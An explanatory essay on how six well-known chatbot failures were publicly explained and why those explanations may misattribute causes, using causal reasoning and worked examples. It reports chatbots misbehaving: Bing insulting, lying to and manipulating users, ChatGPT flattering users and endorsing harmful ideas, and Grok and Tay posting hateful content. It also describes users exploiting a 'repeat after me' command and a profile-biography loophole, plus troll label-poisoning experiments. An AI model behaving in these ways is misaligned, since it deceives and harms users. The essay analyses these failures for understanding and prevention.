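# Why public explanations of famous chatbot failures may misidentify the causes

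## What happened in the famous chatbot failures, and what was blamed?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay soon denied the Holocaust and abused a well-known game developer, as Ingram reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016). Microsoft took it down after sixteen hours. By then it had posted about 93,000 tweets, according to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016). In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

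The same question arises in several later cases, in which companies, journalists and critics have blamed long conversations, users' ratings or a line of instructions. The answer matters because a company that blames long conversations will shorten them, and one that blames trolls will look for ways to keep trolls out. If the cause lay elsewhere, or if several things had to combine, the fix leaves part of the problem in place. Chatbots have continued to fail. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 users exploited a loophole involving profile biographies to get Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to post offensive messages on the social network X. Two months later Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, described a series of problems at Meta and X.

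### Where a fault can lie

A *deployment* is a chatbot as a company offers it on a particular platform, including its model, instructions, filters and users. A fault can be in any of these or in how they combine.

Developers build a chatbot on a base model, which they train on a very large body of text to predict the next word. The model can reproduce whatever that text contains. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said Grok's toxic posts did not surprise him because models of this kind begin with unfiltered data from the internet.

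The maker then trains the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They then have it respond to prompts, score the responses, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called *reward signals*, and they may measure whether an answer is correct or whether users like it. Training a model towards answers that people rate highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

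Even if every signal works, the balance between them can be wrong. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total and popularity for 30%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.69. If accuracy counts for 40% and popularity for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66, though no individual score has changed.

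The *system prompt* consists of written instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message. Microsoft calls it a metaprompt, and in *The new Bing* (2023) the company offers "communicate in the user's language of choice" as a sample line. Other lines are less innocent. In February 2025 X users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the line and that the company had since removed it, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

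Many chatbots also take in text that neither the operator nor the user wrote. Microsoft explains that when someone asks Bing's chatbot a question, the model receives the question together with the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results. Anyone who can get a web page, a post or a profile into that input has some influence over the answer, which is presumably how a biography on X could become a loophole in August 2026.

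Filters check the text going into or coming out of a chatbot. Bing's filters flag harmful material in a query or a draft answer, and the system can then withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. A filter may be missing, or it may let through text it should block. On 8 July 2025, Grok publicly praised Hitler, and any filter then in place did not stop the posts. That evening, Grok's official account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

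Unlike a chatbot in a private window, whose remarks reach one person, Tay and Grok posted publicly, where some people enjoyed provoking them. Neff and Nagy cite a technology writer who found users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan sharing a way to make Tay repeat racist statements.

The final step is the decision to launch. Before OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, some of its expert testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off. But in an *A/B test*, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares what they do, the people who had the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

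### Words for causes

A *public explanation* is any cause that the maker, the press or commentators give for a failure, whether or not anyone has tested it. Microsoft's "coordinated attack" explanation and a columnist's guess both count.

The *trigger* is the change or event that came just before the failure. A *standing condition* is something already in place without which the trigger would have done less harm. In ChatGPT's case, the trigger was a new version that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, which turned out to be markedly more sycophantic. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. One standing condition was that OpenAI did not require new versions to be tested for sycophancy before release, although it had researchers working on related problems.

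A *contributing factor* made the failure more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it alone. Triggers and standing conditions can both be contributing factors, because the term does not depend on when a cause arose. OpenAI's remarks about memory, the feature that carries over information from a user's earlier chats, fit this definition. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

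A *comparator* is another deployment, or the same one at another time, that shares the blamed factor and can be compared with the failed one. If someone blames long conversations for a chatbot's hostility, any other chatbot that allows long conversations is a possible comparator.

### Six cases and their explanations

Two of the six cases fit the word "chatbot" only loosely. Galactica, which Meta put online in November 2022, was a public demonstration of a language model for scientists. Google's Gemini was a chatbot, but the problem was with the pictures it produced on request with the help of a separate image model.

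In the two oldest cases, the makers largely blamed the public. Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight" and took responsibility for it, but still described what happened to Tay as an attack, as did much of the press. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, coded 56 news stories in Spanish and English. Twitter users were the responsible party in 40% of them, and Microsoft in 17%. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, had noticed this emphasis on users within days of the event, and thought it odd that so few people asked about the designers. But Neff and Nagy quote critics who blamed Microsoft for putting an easily abused bot on a site with a known harassment problem.

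Gizmodo reported that Galactica's output included a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Judging by the text in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback in its notice but gave no reason for pausing the demo. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained of people "casually misusing it". A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave VentureBeat (2023) a different explanation, saying that the public had expected a product but Galactica was a research project.

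The makers of Bing and Gemini talked about their own systems. In February 2023, according to a report on TechYes, Bing's chatbot insulted users, lied to them and manipulated them emotionally. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* gave two reasons: sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and the model sometimes took on the user's tone. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced Microsoft's remedy, a cap on the length of chats.

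Google also gave two causes for Gemini's image failures. Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had separately become far more cautious than intended. Some users blamed an anti-white bias, according to Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*.

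Explanations of the two 2025 failures shifted within days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes ChatGPT telling a user "you just said something deep as hell without flinching", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the chatbot also endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, on 2 May, said that several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may together have caused the problem. Yet the newsletter item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that OpenAI had named the ratings as the cause.

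Three explanations for Grok's behavior appeared in four days. Reporters pointed to a new line in the system prompt, which told the chatbot not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Then xAI said that a code update had brought back outdated instructions, and it quoted three lines that it blamed. None of the three, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), is the line the reporters had identified, though one has a similar meaning.

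| Case | What users saw | Who blamed what | What the maker did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft), March 2016 | Racist and sexist posts | Microsoft and much of the press: coordinated abuse. Critics: careless design | Withdrew it after 16 hours; a relaunch a week later also ended quickly | Neff and Nagy |
| Galactica (Meta), November 2022 | Plausible but false scientific text | Critics: invented facts. LeCun: misuse. Pineau: wrong expectations | Closed the public demo within three days | VentureBeat |
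| Bing chat (Microsoft), February 2023 | Insults, lies, emotional manipulation | Microsoft: very long sessions and mirroring of the user's tone | Capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day | Microsoft |
| Gemini images (Google), February 2024 | Historically absurd pictures; refusals | Google: tuning for variety, and excess caution. Critics: anti-white bias | Paused all images of people | Raghavan |
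| ChatGPT update (OpenAI), April 2025 | Flattery; support for harmful ideas | OpenAI: first short-term feedback, then several changes combined | Restored the earlier version | OpenAI |
| Grok (xAI), July 2025 | Praise of Hitler; antisemitic posts | Press: the "politically incorrect" line. Musk: compliance with users. xAI: outdated instructions | Halted replies, removed the old instructions | Engadget |

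### What counts as a failure

Here, a *failure* is harmful or embarrassing output that led the maker to withdraw or restrict the product. All six cases qualify, though the makers' responses ranged from withdrawing Tay to limiting the length of Bing's chats.

Outsiders can apply this definition because withdrawals are public, but a withdrawal depends on how people react as well as on what the machine produces. LeCun said that Meta removed Galactica because the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica invented facts less often than other models did, but this comparison deserves some caution because she was defending her own company's work and the article gives no figures. Two weeks after the Galactica demo closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, acknowledged in the announcement that it too could produce plausible falsehoods, and kept it online. Within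 two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

A list drawn up in this way omits bad output that nobody noticed, or whose maker waited for the criticism to pass, and it probably leans towards products with large and vocal audiences. It also confuses why the system produced the output with why the company backed down. Angry tweets may well explain why Meta closed the Galactica demo, but not why Galactica produced the study about crushed glass.

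## How can chatbots that did not fail test an explanation?

Galactica was taken offline, but ChatGPT stayed online even though it too could invent facts. Inventing facts was therefore not enough by itself to force a chatbot offline in late 2022. ChatGPT's survival does not settle whether invented facts were a major reason for Galactica's withdrawal, and they may have been. These two points are easy to confuse because "X caused the failure" can mean several things, including that X was enough by itself or that X contributed.

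### Four claims in one sentence

Take an invented case. A chatbot that learns from its users starts to insult them, and its maker blames the learning. The maker could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | In the invented case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| X was enough alone | Any chatbot that learns from users will end up insulting them | A chatbot that learns from users and does not insult them |
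| X was needed | Without the learning, this chatbot would not have insulted anyone | Evidence that it would have done so anyway |
| X raised the risk | Learning makes insults more likely | Equal failure rates in otherwise similar chatbots with and without learning |
| X was the last thing to change | The maker switched learning on just before the insults began | A record of a later change |

A cause is *sufficient* if it can produce the effect alone, and *necessary* if the effect cannot happen without it. A polite chatbot that learns from its users refutes only the claim that learning is sufficient to make a chatbot rude. It does not show whether learning was necessary in the case of the rude chatbot, which might have stayed polite without it. It also does not refute the claim that learning raises the risk of rudeness, since a factor that makes one chatbot in ten rude leaves the other nine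 polite. Finally, another company's chatbot cannot establish when the rude chatbot's maker switched learning on, because that date has to come from the maker's own records.

A chatbot that insults people without any learning shows that insults can arise in other ways, but the chatbot under investigation may still have needed learning to produce them. Even showing that a failure would have happened anyway does not always rule out a suspected cause. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses two criminals whose boss would have sent others if they had stayed at home. They caused the crime even though it would have happened without them. Similarly, one group of abusers could have caused a chatbot's failure even if a second group was ready to take over.

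### Causes that work in combination

Mackie's main example is a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. They are right to call it the cause because it was enough to start the fire when combined with flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place, and those conditions would not have started the fire without it. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing flammable nearby or a sprinkler in the right place. It was also not necessary for a fire, because someone could have started one by knocking over a lighted oil stove.

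Mackie's name for a cause of this sort is an *INUS condition*, an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a combination that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient. In symbols, the effect P occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y

where A is the blamed factor, X is the rest of the combination, and Y covers every other route to the same effect. Neither A nor X is enough on its own. For the invented chatbot, A is learning from users, X is a supply of abusive users and the lack of a filter, and Y might be a system prompt that asks for insults. A chatbot that learns from users behind a good filter has A but lacks part of X, so it stays polite. That is what the formula predicts, and it is no evidence that learning was innocent in the chatbot that failed.

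On this account, someone who says that A caused a particular failure is committed to four claims: A belongs to some sufficient combination of factors, A was present, the rest of that combination was present, and no sufficient combination without A was present. A maker who blames learning without checking the system prompt has not established the fourth claim. But an explanation need not list every other factor in A's combination. Mackie points out that people can know that one factor contributed without knowing all the others, much as they can know that someone is at the door without knowing who.

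Mackie also considers it arbitrary to single out one necessary part of the combination as the "main" cause. Engineers take a similar view of breakdowns in large websites. According to Kitchen Soap, a blog on running such systems, these failures have several contributing causes, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". That seems a sensible starting point for explaining a chatbot's failure, since a chatbot depends on its model, instructions, filters and users all at once. A particular failure could still have a simpler explanation.

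What counts as the cause also depends on the comparison. Mackie asks what caused a man's skin cancer. A dose of radiation may explain why he developed it now and not earlier in life, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Similarly, if a rude chatbot is compared only with other chatbots that learn from users, learning cannot explain the difference, and something else must, perhaps a missing filter. If it is compared with its own earlier version, which did not learn, the explanation may well be learning. Both answers can be correct. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies in social science, observes that arguments over biased samples often get stuck on which frame of comparison is right.

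### Mill's methods of agreement and difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the classic rules for finding causes by comparison in *A System of Logic* (1843). Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) explains the rules and their weaknesses for political scientists. In the *method of agreement*, an investigator compares several cases in which the effect occurred and looks for the one circumstance they share. If three chatbots insult their users and have nothing in common except that they learn, this suggests that learning is the cause. In the *method of difference*, the investigator compares a case in which the effect occurred with one in which it did not, where the two cases differ in only one respect. That difference is then the cause, or an indispensable part of it.

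The method of agreement is unreliable when an effect can have more than one cause. If one chatbot picked up its insults from users, another from its training data and a third from its system prompt, it would be a coincidence that all three learned from users. Sekhon notes that Mill's rules strictly work only if the effect has a single possible cause, the cause always produces the effect, and there are no measurement errors. Chatbots hardly meet these conditions. For example, the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

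The method of difference works better, as Mackie shows with an argument that allows for several causes. Suppose chatbot 1 failed and chatbot 2 did not. Then at least one combination of conditions sufficient for failure was complete in chatbot 1, while none was complete in chatbot 2. Whatever completed the combination in chatbot 1 must be a difference between the two chatbots. If the only relevant difference is that chatbot 1 learns from users, then learning from users was part of the combination. If there are five differences, the cause is among those five.

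Mackie warns that although the argument places at least one cause among the differences, it does not show that the shared features are irrelevant. If two chatbots both learn from users but only one is rude, they must differ in some other relevant way, but learning may still have been necessary for the rudeness.

Sekhon quotes Mill on people who ask how something can have helped one country to prosper when another has prospered without it. Mill called such reasoning "ludicrous" and wanted to send people who used it back to study one of the easier physical sciences.

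### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example of 100 chatbots, 4 of the 40 that learn from their users fail, as do 3 of the 60 that do not.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from users | 4 | 36 | 40 | 10% |
| Does not learn | 3 | 57 | 60 | 5% |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 | 7% |

A journalist who collects the 7 failures finds that 4 of them, or 57%, involved chatbots that learn. That figure alone doesn't show whether learning raises the risk of failure. It has to be compared with the share of all chatbots that learn, which is 40% in the table. If the same 7 failures had come from 80 chatbots that learn and 20 that do not, 57% of the failures would still involve learning. But only 5% of the chatbots that learn would have failed, compared with 15% of the others, so learning would appear to protect against failure.

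Of the 40 chatbots that learn from users, 36 never caused trouble, so learning from users is not sufficient to cause a failure. But the other 4 did fail, a rate of 10%, compared with 5% among chatbots that don't learn from users. At the 5% rate, 40 chatbots would have produced 2 failures. If the groups are otherwise alike, learning therefore accounts for about 2 of the 4 failures, though we can't tell from the table which ones.

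The doubled failure rate may also be luck. If learning made no difference and the 7 failures fell at random among the 100 chatbots, 4 or more would land in the learning group about 28% of the time. Even a doubled rate is weak evidence with so few failures, and there are even fewer real cases.

### Why failures alone mislead

Choosing cases because they share the result one wants to explain is called selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how this can undermine a respectable theory. Many scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government tightly controlled workers and unions, and the scholars concluded that such control helped an economy grow.

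Geddes objected that this research had identified what the successes had in common without checking whether slow-growing countries lacked it. She therefore scored a much larger set of developing countries on how far they repressed labor, from 1 for free unions to 4 for banned or wholly controlled ones, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slight trend was opposite to what the theory predicted. Geddes added that such a simple test could not prove the theory false, since other influences might be hiding a real effect.

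Her paper also shows that the mistake can be made indirectly. Among East Asian countries alone, more repressive countries did tend to grow faster, and repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asia was growing unusually fast, so choosing countries there came close to choosing them for their growth. Sampling chatbots from newspaper archives creates a similar problem, because newspapers write about chatbots that misbehave.

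Leaving out the successes can also hide a real cause. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, investigators suspected that cold weather had damaged the rubber O-ring seals in its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident plotted seal damage against temperature twice, once for the flights with damage and once for all flights. The first plot cannot show whether cold launches had seal damage more often than warm ones, because it omits the launches without damage.

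Researchers can still draw a wrong conclusion after including the successes, as Geddes herself may have done. She criticized the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had linked foreign threats to the revolutions in France, Russia and China. In Latin America, Geddes found seven cases in which a country lost a war, was invaded or lost territory but had no revolution within twenty years. She also found two revolutions without any such defeat. Sekhon agrees that these cases rule out foreign threat as a necessary or a sufficient cause, but he also compared how often revolutions occurred with and without a defeat. One defeat in eight was followed by revolution. Among twenty-year periods without a defeat, the rate was about one in eighteen by his most cautious estimate and one in thirty-four by a broader one. Geddes's counterexamples are thus compatible with foreign threat more than doubling the risk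 of revolution, just as the 36 harmless chatbots are compatible with a risk from learning. But the one-in-eight figure rests on a single revolution, in Bolivia in 1952, and Sekhon does not claim that the difference is statistically significant.

According to Seawright, other scholars have disputed Geddes's criticism of case studies, and specialists in qualitative methods no longer give it much attention. A close study of one failure can reveal things that a table cannot. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from failures alone.

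### The same product before and after a change

The most useful comparison is usually with the failed product itself, shortly before it failed. Mackie's example is blue litmus paper that turns red when someone dips it into a liquid. The same paper before dipping serves as the case without the effect, and apart from the dipping, nothing else has changed as far as anyone can see. A chatbot that was polite on Monday, received one new instruction on Tuesday and insulted people on Wednesday allows nearly as good a comparison, because its model, its filters and most of its users stayed the same. Comparing products from different companies is usually less informative, because they may differ in hundreds of ways, many of them secret.

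The evidence is stronger if the maker can reverse the change. If the insults stop when the maker removes the instruction and return when the maker restores it, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Engineers who suspect several components can run an *ablation*, an experiment in which they remove one component at a time to see which removal makes the effect disappear.

Updates often contain many changes, however. Comparing the old version with the new one then shows only that the update introduced the fault. Mackie regards this as a normal stage of discovery. People first learn that wine makes them drunk, and later that the alcohol in it does. Similarly, a company that stops at "the update caused it" has not yet identified which change in the update was responsible.

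Comparing a chatbot before and after a change is also difficult because its users may change at the same time. News of a strange answer attracts people who want to produce more like it. A chatbot that fails on its first day in public also has hardly any earlier record to compare. An A/B test avoids the problem of changing users because both versions run at the same time. Sekhon explains that if people are assigned to the two groups at random, and the sample is large enough, the groups should be alike even in ways that nobody has measured. But a company must still measure the right thing, and OpenAI's A/B tests in April 2025 did not reveal the flattery.

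### Where comparators can mislead

Most comparators are therefore other products, which differ from the failed one in many ways at once. Sekhon raises this problem for revolutions. A weak state may be more likely both to suffer a revolution and to attract a foreign attack, so the two could occur together even if attacks did nothing to cause revolutions. Exposure to hostile users could similarly make learning and failure occur together in chatbots. Suppose that in the invented table, 20 of the chatbots that learn and 15 of those that do not learn post in public, where troublemakers gather, and that all 7 failures occur there. Then 4 of the 20 public chatbots that learn fail, as do 3 of the 15 that do not, which is 20% in both groups. Learning makes no difference, and the doubled rate in the full table comes entirely from where the chatbots post.

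Unreported failures distort the comparison too. A chatbot with few users can insult them for weeks before any journalist hears of it, and be counted as a success in the meantime. If 3 failures among the chatbots that do not learn had gone unreported, the true failure rate in that group would be 6 in 60, or 10%, the same as among the chatbots that learn. A lack of reports is good evidence of good behavior only when a product has many users and some of them are trying to make it misbehave.

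The blamed factor may also vary in strength. "Learns from users" could describe a chatbot that remembers a name until the end of a conversation, or one that learns from everything strangers type and repeats it to the public. If only 10 of the 40 chatbots in the table learn in the stronger way, and all 4 failures are among them, those 10 have a failure rate of 40% and the other 30 have a rate of zero. The other 30 would then be no evidence that the stronger kind of learning is safe, even though they also learn from users.

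### How much proof is enough?

Accident investigators have had to decide how sure they must be before calling something a cause. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. A factor also qualifies if, without it, another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. Investigators must establish that the factor existed and that it had an influence.

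The last part of the definition lets investigators work backwards one step at a time. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* calls this a "link-by-link" approach and contrasts it with inquiries into responsibility, which generally relate each factor directly to the accident. For a chatbot, a missing test would count as a contributing factor if the test would probably have stopped a bad update and that update probably caused the failure.

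For the bureau, "probably" means a likelihood of more than 66% for factors close to the accident, whereas civil courts require more than 50% (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The evidence in the invented table would not meet either standard. About 2 of the 4 failures among chatbots that learn would have happened anyway, so the chance that learning made the difference in any one of them is about 50%. This assumes that the groups are otherwise alike and that learning never prevents a failure. Learning would have to triple the risk for that chance to reach two-thirds. There would then be 6 failures among the 40 instead of 4, and about 4 of the 6 would be due to learning.

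Nobody has failure rates like these for Tay, Bing chat, ChatGPT or Grok, so the standard for them has to rely on judgment. The claim that a factor was enough on its own to cause a failure is wrong if another chatbot had that factor to a similar degree, had similar users, was prominent enough for a failure to become known, and did not fail in the same way. A factor *probably contributed* if the evidence makes it about twice as likely as not that the failure would have been absent or milder without it. Such evidence will usually come from comparing the same product before and after a change, or from an experiment that isolates the factor. A factor *may have contributed* if the evidence for it comes from comparisons between different products, or only from the maker's word. Ruling a factor out would require removing it and finding that the chatbot still failed as often and as badly.

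## Did Microsoft's Tay turn racist because it learned from its users?

Users dictated the racism in many of Tay's most notorious tweets after finding that it would publish whatever followed the words "repeat after me", so Tay did not have to learn anything to post them. Tay posted other offensive tweets without that command, and people usually explain those by saying it had learned from Twitter. There is little evidence for this, and most of the data that could confirm or refute it is in Microsoft's logs.

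### Three days in March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on the morning of 23 March, on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Russell Thomas, who had worked in software development, reconstructed the day from tweets and 4chan posts for the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 somebody started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a 4chan board whose users like to provoke respectable people. For almost six hours they baited the chatbot more or less at random. They got some laughs, but Thomas saw no sign that they had changed the way it talked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the "repeat after me" command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that it worked.

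Tay signed off just after midnight with a tweet about humans needing sleep. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, though other counts are slightly lower. Thomas gives no time zone. The trolls had the command for about seven hours if his times are Eastern and about four if they are Pacific.

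Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. On Thursday the company first pointed to Tay's learning, telling Business Insider that "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and that these responses reflected how some people were talking to Tay. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes another statement from that day, in which Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published the apology that described a coordinated attack. He wrote that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that Microsoft was working to fix it, but he did not identify the vulnerability, which was probably the "repeat after me" command.

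Much of the press continued to attribute Tay's racist tweets to learning from users. *The New York Times* reported in a headline that Microsoft had created a bot to learn from users and that it "Quickly Became a Racist Jerk". O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* includes this and several similar headlines. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gave two causes, saying that trolls exploited Tay's "repeat after me" command and that Tay also "internalized some of the language" they taught it, which it then used unprompted.

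Deleting the command would have fixed Tay if the command caused the racist posts, but not if Tay picked up its users' views, because another hostile group could then have made it racist again.

### Copying, learning or something else

A screenshot of an offensive tweet does not show where the words came from. Tay may have copied them on command. It may have picked them up from one user and repeated them to another, which is what people usually mean when they say it learned. It may have agreed with a leading question and retained nothing from the exchange. Or the words may have come from the material Microsoft trained it on before launch, which according to IEEE Spectrum consisted of anonymized public data and some lines by professional comedians.

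Thomas at first believed that Tay had learned the dictated phrases. He wrote that they had entered its language system, where it could reuse and recombine them, and that the trolls reinforced them with every exchange. Then he looked for the phrases in Tay's later tweets, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update to the same post. As far as he could tell, Tay had produced the dictated text only in direct response to the command, and the trolls had spread it by retweeting it and sharing screenshots.

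Thomas's search could easily have missed something, because Microsoft started deleting the worst tweets on Thursday morning and he had to rely on copies in Google's cache. But those who say that Tay learned its racism need at least one example of a phrase that a user planted and Tay later repeated to somebody else, and neither Thomas nor the journalists cited here produced one.

Tay did give a handful of offensive replies that nobody had dictated. In the best-known case, a user in an unremarkable conversation asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum presents this as language that Tay had absorbed from trolls. Thomas, who found the exchange in the cache and confirmed that no command came before it, took it for an ordinary blunder by a program that builds sentences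 out of a large collection of text. He thought the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and combined them in the wrong way. If asked whether Gervais was a Christian, it might similarly have answered that he had learned religion from Jesus.

Thomas's reading seems more natural, since the reply is nonsense and unlike anything a troll would bother to teach, but he was guessing about a program he had never seen. The Verge found other undictated replies that don't clearly support either explanation. Tay called Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another. It also called feminism a cult and, within the same fifteen hours, said it loved feminism. A chatbot would contradict itself like this whether it drew on a mixed body of old text or learned from thousands of users who disagreed with one another.

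Microsoft could use its logs to distinguish between these possibilities. They should show which message each tweet answered, which part of the program produced the reply, and when the words entered the system. If Tay learned during the day, offensive replies should have become more common over time, even excluding dictated ones, and planted phrases should have appeared in conversations with people who had not planted them. If the original data caused the problem, the rate of offensive replies to similar questions should have been about the same in the first hour as in the last. The logs from Kik and GroupMe would be especially useful because they record the same chatbot on the same day with different users.

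Tay may not even have been able to learn within sixteen hours. Microsoft advertised that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it. But Lee wrote in his apology that Microsoft put Tay in front of more people because "we expected to learn more", and "we" could just as well mean the engineers.

### XiaoIce, which learned from users for years

Microsoft launched an earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in May 2014, and some 40 million people were using it by the time Tay was released. Lee wrote that this success had led the company to wonder whether a similar chatbot would do as well in a very different culture. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, XiaoIce had apparently had no major incident before Tay's release.

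*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that keeps a database of messages paired with replies. The earliest pairs came from social networks, forums and comment sections. After the launch, Microsoft added XiaoIce's own conversations with its users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. When someone writes to XiaoIce, the program first rewrites the message so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "him" with a name. It then retrieves up to 400 stored replies to similar messages. A neural network trained on the same database composes up to 20 more, and further candidates come from lectures and news articles. A ranking program then chooses among all the candidates. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. The paper does not specify how many of these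 replies were originally written by users and how many by XiaoIce, so the 70% can't be taken as the users' share.

Software filters conversations before they enter the database. It labels each pair by topic, mood and intent, and keeps the pair only if the reply is empathetic and suits XiaoIce's character, a reliable and affectionate 18-year-old girl. It also removes personal information, garbled text and inappropriate content. Microsoft had chosen this character with abuse in mind. Its staff sorted millions of people by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests, found that most of the well-behaved ones were young women, and designed XiaoIce to match.

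XiaoIce learned from its users on an enormous scale, in front of a large public, without turning racist in a day. This refutes the broad popular explanation that learning from users is enough to make a chatbot racist. It does not refute the narrower claim that a chatbot will turn racist if it learns from hostile users immediately and without a filter, because XiaoIce did not learn that way.

According to press reports at the time, the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging service QQ in the summer of 2017 after users circulated unpatriotic answers the chatbot had given, including that its dream was to go to America. This was a different failure from Tay's, and the reports do not establish whether XiaoIce had picked up the answer from a user.

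### Learning at once and learning later

Some chatbots learn while people are using them. One person's message alters the model or its stored phrases, and seconds later the next person may get a reply based on it, before anyone has time to check the message. If that reply provokes more messages like the first, the effect grows. A chatbot that learns from stored conversations changes only when its maker decides to update it. The maker saves the conversations, removes the bad ones, trains a new version on the rest, and tests it before releasing it.

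In a sample of messages that Americans sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, raters judged 10.3% to be inappropriate. Out of 1,000 such messages, a filter that caught 95% of the inappropriate ones and wrongly rejected none of the others would leave about 5 inappropriate messages among roughly 900, or about 0.6%. Real filters also discard some good messages, and they work less well against people who are trying to fool them.

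*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much damage trolls can do. The researchers trained a program to tell safe sentences from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When all the users were honest, the program's error rate was 4%. When half were trolls who mislabeled 80% of sentences, it rose to 31%. The researchers then compared each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other data. They removed all labels from users who disagreed with the model too often, along with individual suspicious labels from the remaining users, and the error rate fell to 12%.

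The same combined filter did worse than ordinary training when trolls submitted only cleverly disguised abuse and labeled all of it safe, with an error rate of 28% instead of 21%. The experiment tested a program that judges sentences, not one that writes them, so it isn't direct evidence about Tay. It does make the popular explanation plausible in principle, because it shows that a model that treats all users' input as reliable can perform badly when many of those users are hostile.

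### BlenderBot 3, which offended before it had learned

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults on 5 August 2022. Meyer (2022) reported that within days the chatbot was repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. It also claimed to be a Christian and a plumber. Meta defended the launch, pointing out that it had warned people about incorrect and inconsistent answers, and kept the site open.

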